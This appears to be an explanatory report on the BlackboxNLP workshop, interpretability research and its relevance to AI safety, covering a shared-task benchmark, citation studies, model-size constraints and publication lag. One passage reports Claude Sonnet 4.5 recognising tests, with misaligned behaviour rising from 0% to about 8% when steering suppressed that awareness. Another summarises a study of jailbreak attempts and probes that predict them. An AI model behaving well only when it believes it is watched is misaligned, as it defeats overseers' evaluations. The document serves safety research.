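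Anthropic developed the method behind circuit-tracer and released the library in May 2025, six months before the workshop. Hanna and Piotrowski developed the library on the company's fellowship programme. For both Gemma Scope and circuit-tracer, most of the influence ran from the laboratories to the workshop. BlackboxNLP gave the authors peer review and an audience of NLP researchers, who could use the tools in their own studies.

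### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP's 2025 shared task tried to provide a common test for comparing methods from different laboratories, which is harder for one laboratory to do alone. The organisers used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger, Wiegreffe and others had presented at ICML that year. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the task's two tracks.

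In the circuit track, participants ranked a model's components and connections by importance. The organisers kept between 0.1% and 50% of the model and replaced the activations everywhere else with those from a contrasting input. They then calculated how much of the model's behaviour survived, which they called faithfulness:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m measures how much higher the model scores the correct answer than the one for the contrasting input. If m is 4 for the full model, −2 with everything replaced and 2.5 for the circuit, faithfulness is 4.5 / 6, or 0.75. One score, the circuit-model distance, measures how far faithfulness is from 1 across all circuit sizes, so 0 is best. The other, the circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that help the model answer correctly. It can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that work against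 the correct answer.

In the other track, participants looked for features that represent causal variables, such as the continent in the sentence "Paris is on the continent of". The organisers then replaced those features with their values for a city on another continent. The score is the percentage of cases in which the answer changed as expected.

| Task and model | Measure | Best baseline | Best submission |
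|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name, GPT-2 Small | Distance (lower is better) | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 8B | Distance (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name, GPT-2 Small | Performance ratio (higher is better) | 2.30 | 2.43 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name, Gemma 2 2B | Performance ratio (higher is better) | 3.20 | 3.01 |
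| Finding the variable for a city's country, Llama 3.1 8B | Expected changes, average over layers | 58% | 70% |
| Finding the variable for carrying the one in addition, Llama 3.1 8B | Expected changes, average over layers | 54% | 53% |

The gains that Arad and colleagues emphasise were uneven. On some circuit tasks, existing methods were already close to a perfect distance score, which left little to improve. The baselines included edge attribution patching, from the BlackboxNLP 2024 paper on attribution patching. One successful team averaged several such methods, and another discarded connections that helped on some examples and hurt on others.

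The winning team achieved the larger gains in the variable track by adding non-linear steps to an existing linear method. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can find almost any variable, including one the model does not contain. They compare this with the memorisation problem in probes and ask for more controls. The simpler of the winning team's two methods did about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring.

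Few people took part. Four teams submitted ten methods, and eight of the nine members of the only team in the variable track also belonged to a team in the circuit track. Arad and Belinkov, two of the organisers, were on another team. Some researchers have noticed the results, since *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) cites two of the teams' papers, but a citation doesn't show that anyone chose a method because it scored well. The tasks concerned names, arithmetic, school science and facts about cities, so a safety team would still have to find out whether a winning method also works on deception or misuse.

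### Citations and opinions within NLP

The broadest attempt to measure the influence of interpretability research looks at its influence on NLP, not on safety. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024) covers 185,384 papers, made up of all papers from the ACL and EMNLP conferences between 2018 and 2023, the papers they cited, and the papers that cited them. It also reports a survey of 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability or analysis.

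Papers on interpretability and analysis received more citations from outside the subfield than from within it. A randomly chosen one from 2023 had a 57% chance of being cited more than a randomly chosen paper on machine translation. Of the respondents who worked on other subjects, 60% said this research had given them ideas. Most respondents thought NLP would have progressed more slowly without it, but few thought progress would have been impossible.

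The influence was weaker on the field's best-known work. Mosbach and colleagues examined the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, most of which introduced popular models, datasets or methods. According to automatic labels from the search engine Semantic Scholar, 28 of the 50 were not highly influenced by any interpretability paper. In the survey, 31% of respondents said interpretability was not important for engineering large language models, a higher share than for any other subject in the question.

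This evidence can't establish how much BlackboxNLP has influenced safety research. Mosbach and colleagues deliberately measured effects on NLP, and a method that doesn't improve translation systems could still help detect deception. They also left BlackboxNLP, the machine-learning conferences and the alignment forums out of their initial set of papers, so a BlackboxNLP paper could enter the data only through a citation to or from an ACL or EMNLP paper. They would probably have missed a forum post that used a result from the workshop.

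### What interpretability contributes to alignment

The workshop's influence on safety also depends on whether interpretability helps with safety at all. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that trying to explain models from their smallest parts upwards is a mistake. In their view, large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour we should not expect to reduce to a few simple mechanisms. They recommended starting instead from high-level patterns in a model's representations.

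The Dallas experiment partly answers Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection, since a short explanation correctly predicted what would happen when the researchers changed the model. But it covers only one prompt, and such explanations are hard to combine, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect. Their objection is much weaker against probes and steering, which don't require a full account of how the model works.

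Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved towards these simpler methods. In December, Nanda (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had turned away from ambitious reverse engineering over the past year. It would work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and judge its progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. Nanda urged other researchers who share these goals, including academics, to do the same. The team's new scope includes much that is not mechanistic interpretability.

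In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda began with Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model could often tell when it was being tested, so good behaviour in a test might not carry over to ordinary use. Its measured rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, but rose to about 8% when Anthropic's researchers used steering to suppress its awareness of being tested. The researchers found, without reverse-engineering a circuit, that the original tests had made the model look safer than it was.

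The NLP community's long experience with the weaknesses of methods like probes and steering will become more useful to safety teams if they rely more on these methods. For example, a model may behave worse when researchers use steering to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. This does not by itself prove that the model had been behaving well because it recognised the test, since steering can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to the concept it targets. Researchers can check by steering with random vectors of the same size and seeing whether bad behaviour rises as much.

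## Whether academic analysis lags behind frontier models

The complaint that academic interpretability lags behind frontier models, the most capable available at a given time, combines three claims: that academics study weaker models; that they study simpler behaviour than people now rely on, often a single predicted word instead of a long chain of reasoning; and that they can't examine the internals of closed models. These problems need different remedies. For example, more computing power would let a university study a larger open-weight model but would not give it access to GPT-5's activations.

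### Weaker models

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) identified the largest open-weight model in each of 184 papers from a review of interpretability research. It compared these models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, on which guessing gives 25%. In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, even the largest model scored below 40%. Few papers covered models that scored 70% or more.

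Earlier researchers had access to few capable models, but the pattern continued after better ones came out. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering is part of the reason. Each parameter usually takes two bytes of memory, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes, or two high-end chips with 80 gigabytes each. Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest open-weight model at the time, needs about 810 gigabytes, or at least 11 such chips. Researchers must then split the model across the chips and adapt their experiment to the split version.

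The survey counts earlier work, so it can't show which models researchers use in 2026. Its papers came from a review rather than a random sample, and where a model had no recorded MMLU score, the group estimated one from similar models. It also covers interpretability papers in general, so the 60.6% doesn't show whether universities lag further behind than companies.

The proceedings of BlackboxNLP (2025) allow a rough check on the workshop itself. They contain 32 archival papers, including those on the shared task. In eight of the 32 abstracts, the authors name a model or give its size:

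| Subject of the paper | Models or sizes in the abstract |
|---|---|
| A cheaper way to train small models | 11 to 66 million parameters |
| Preventing leaks of personal data | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B |
| The circuit-tracer library | Up to 14 billion parameters |
| Prepositional phrases | Gemma 2, size not given |
| Merging models | Qwen2.5 family, sizes not given |
| Chinese classifiers | BERT and unnamed larger models |
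| Finding circuits by tracing paths | GPT-2 Small and Qwen2.5 |
| Translating sentences into logic | T5 Small, T5 Base, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 |

The largest model in the table has 14 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, which had been available since 2024, is about 29 times as large. This count uses only the abstracts, and the other 24 abstracts refer to language models in general, so some of those papers may cover larger ones.

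GPT-5 is the exception in the table because it was only about three months old when the workshop met. Funakura, Kim and Mineshima had it translate sentences into formal logic, then used a theorem prover to check whether each translation meant the same as the correct formula. They needed only the model's answers, which anyone can buy from OpenAI. Academics can therefore test a new closed model soon after its release, as long as they don't need its activations.

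Small models are useful for studying internals because researchers can train many versions and change one thing at a time. Weiss and colleagues gave this reason for using small models to study ReLoRA, a method that makes training more efficient by adjusting a small set of extra parameters and repeatedly merging them into the model. ReLoRA did worse than ordinary training in models with 11 to 66 million parameters, and the gap grew with model size. Weiss and colleagues accept that it may still work in much larger models.

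Some mechanisms do seem to recur across model sizes. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann studied how language models add numbers. A model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to produce the first digit before it has worked out the later ones. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, which looks as if there is nothing to carry. But the units add up to 12, so a 1 carries into the tens, which then carry a 1 into the hundreds, and the answer is 402. Baeumel and colleagues found that every model they tested, whatever its size, looked only one digit ahead and failed in cases like this, where a carry passes through several digits. This limitation may matter less for models that can write out their working before they answer.

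Other results differ between models. In the 2025 shared task, Brunello and colleagues tested whether a path through the network matters by removing its effects, and compared this with replacing them with effects from a contrasting input. Replacement worked better in GPT-2 Small, but the two methods did not differ significantly in Qwen2.5. The team concluded that it needed larger experiments to tell the methods apart.

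Small models may also be informative for a more general reason. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) observe in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that some failures, such as made-up facts and vulnerability to adversarial inputs, persist or get worse as models grow. They take this as a sign that the failures come from how we currently build models rather than from a lack of capacity. If so, researchers could look for the causes in small models. However, two models can fail in the same way for different reasons, so researchers would still have to repeat the experiment on a large one.

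Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to make such experiments easier. NNsight is free software that lets researchers read or change a model's activations with ordinary code. It records the experiment as an "intervention graph", which specifies the calculations and where each one reads from and writes to the model. It can then send the graph to NDIF, a shared computing service. NDIF runs the experiment on a model already loaded across many chips and returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

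In one demonstration, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and set three of its neurons to a high value, which changed the output from "truth" to "lie". The code takes three lines, and a researcher can move the experiment from a local computer to NDIF by changing one setting.

NDIF lets many users share one copy of a model and the computing resources needed to run it, whereas on an ordinary university cluster each group has to load its own copy. An earlier service, Petals, let people pool their chips over the internet, but it had to send activations back to the user for each custom intervention, which is slow for large models. NDIF avoids this by running the user's code where the model is hosted, and its design supports models as large as Llama 3.1 405B.

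BlackboxNLP has encouraged researchers to use these tools. The organisers of its 2026 Reproducibility Challenge named NDIF and NNsight in the theme on whether findings hold for other models, tasks and software. A small group no longer has to own a dozen expensive chips to take part, but someone has to pay for the shared ones, and users can study only the models that NDIF hosts.

### Simpler behaviour

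An experiment on a large model can still be unrealistic. Orgad and colleagues point out that many mechanistic studies examine how a model predicts a single token, although people use models to generate many tokens. This criticism comes partly from inside the NLP interpretability community, since Saphra, Wiegreffe and Mosbach are among the co-authors.

Single predictions are convenient to study because there is one place to measure, as in the circuit track of the 2025 shared task. A long chain of reasoning has no obvious place to measure, because the model generates thousands of tokens and each becomes part of the input for the next. An early mistake may have no visible effect until much later, and the model may correct it before then. An agent also receives outside information as it works, such as error messages from code it has run.

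A paper from the 2025 workshop shows that an effect can shrink under more practical conditions. Earlier researchers had tried to control the language of a model's answers by changing "language neurons", which are associated with particular languages. Xie and colleagues repeated this with models trained to follow instructions, using prompts that stated which language to use. On average, the intervention reduced output in the wrong language by only 0.83% and improved performance by 0.1%, and the results varied between models and tasks.

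Xie and colleagues found that the intervention made words in the right language more probable, but often not enough for the model to choose them. If it raises a French word from 10% to 30% while an English word remains at 50%, a model that always chooses the most probable word will still write the English one. A researcher who measured only the French word's probability would record a large effect even though the output had not changed.

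Some of the workshop's papers address practical problems. Kirch and colleagues collected 10,800 attempts to jailbreak open-weight models, using 35 attack methods, and trained probes to predict from a model's internal representation of the prompt which attempts would succeed. The probes were accurate on the kinds of attack they were trained on, but their accuracy on other kinds varied. They concluded that different jailbreaks work through different mechanisms. The uneven transfer matters for using such probes as a defence, because attackers will try new methods.

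Frikha and colleagues trained two small models further on emails from the energy company Enron, then used sparse autoencoders to find and suppress features linked to personal information. The rate at which the models leaked email addresses fell from 5.15% to zero, while the models kept more than 99.4% of their original usefulness. The models were far from the frontier, but leaking private data is a practical problem, so a model's size and a task's realism should be judged separately.

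Long reasoning and agents were less common topics at BlackboxNLP in 2025. Four of the 26 extended abstracts had "reasoning" in their titles, including one on tokens at which a model's reasoning changes course. In an archival paper, Parfenova and colleagues simulated 7,500 discussions in which several language models labelled texts together over several rounds. They found that the models' wording converged and that some models influenced the others more than the others influenced them, but they analysed only what the models wrote. None of the 32 archival abstracts describes a study of an agent's internals during tool use.

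Part of the explanation may be what researchers get credit for. Orgad and colleagues argue that a new method is often enough to get a paper accepted, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Even at the ICML 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who considered them insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues want authors to test their methods on large models and natural data, and to compare them with simple alternatives. They cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled a model's output better than interpretability methods.

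They also defend simple tasks as controlled tests, and note that researchers have begun to relax the restrictions. Tal Haklay and colleagues, for example, developed a way to find circuits when inputs differ in length. This allows more natural prompts, but accepting varied inputs does not mean a method can explain a long output. Companies face the same difficulty, since Anthropic's circuit-tracing method still explains only one prompt at a time, so access to a frontier model would not by itself solve the problem.

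### Closed models

Orgad and colleagues see a tension in the field's reliance on open-weight models, because people often justify the research by the dangers of powerful frontier models, many of which are proprietary. A university can't repeat Google's experiments with probes on Gemini or Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, however much computing power it has.

One reply is that academics can develop methods on open-weight models and companies can then apply them to their own. Methods are more likely to transfer than particular findings. A probe trained on Llama won't work on Gemini, because the numbers in the two models' activations have different meanings, but the procedure for training and checking the probe can still be used. For example, Google's engineers could run Hewitt and Liang's control tasks on Gemini without Hewitt and Liang needing access to the model. But outsiders would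 have to trust the company's account of the result.

Open-weight models are also an imperfect substitute because the best closed models have been more capable. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' 2024 comparison, the leading closed models scored higher on MMLU than the leading open-weight ones. Even models with equal scores may have learned from different data and gone through different safety training, so they could reach the same answer in different ways.

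Companies could give outsiders more access without releasing the parameters. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed their system partly in response to earlier proposals for "structured access", in which a developer's service would let researchers see more than the model's final answers. In principle, a company could accept an intervention graph, run it on its own servers and return the results, which would deal with much of the engineering. The company would still have to agree, and researchers can do less about that than about any other constraint. It might refuse because activations can reveal information about the model that it wants to keep secret.

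### The delay before publication

Peer review also takes time. Papers submitted directly to BlackboxNLP were due on 17 July 2026, at least 103 days before the workshop, which the call scheduled for 28 or 29 October. Acceptance decisions were due on 8 September, 53 days after the deadline. Papers already reviewed through ACL Rolling Review, the society's shared reviewing service, could be entered until 28 August, as little as 61 days before the workshop, but they had spent time in review beforehand.

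Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so a paper about the latest model in July could easily be about an older one by October. Authors can avoid most of this delay by posting a preprint when they submit, but the experiments still take time to run, and reviewers may ask for more of them.

Delay is only one reason published work can concern old models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) offers a comparison from outside interpretability research. It examined papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap between the model tested and the best one publicly available at the time of the test was 10.45 points, and it was growing by 4.07 points a year. For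 scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

Slow publication should not affect these figures, since they compare the tested models with the best model available on the day of the test. However, most authors did not report when they ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Estimates that were too late could have inflated the overall gap, but the gap may also be smaller in these papers because authors who report their dates choose their models more carefully.

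Some of the gap came from researchers testing a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family was available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. Gringras and Salahshoor do not know why the researchers made this choice. Interpretability researchers often have a good reason to choose a small model, since they can run more controlled experiments on it. Faster reviewing would get their results to readers sooner, but those results would still be about small models.
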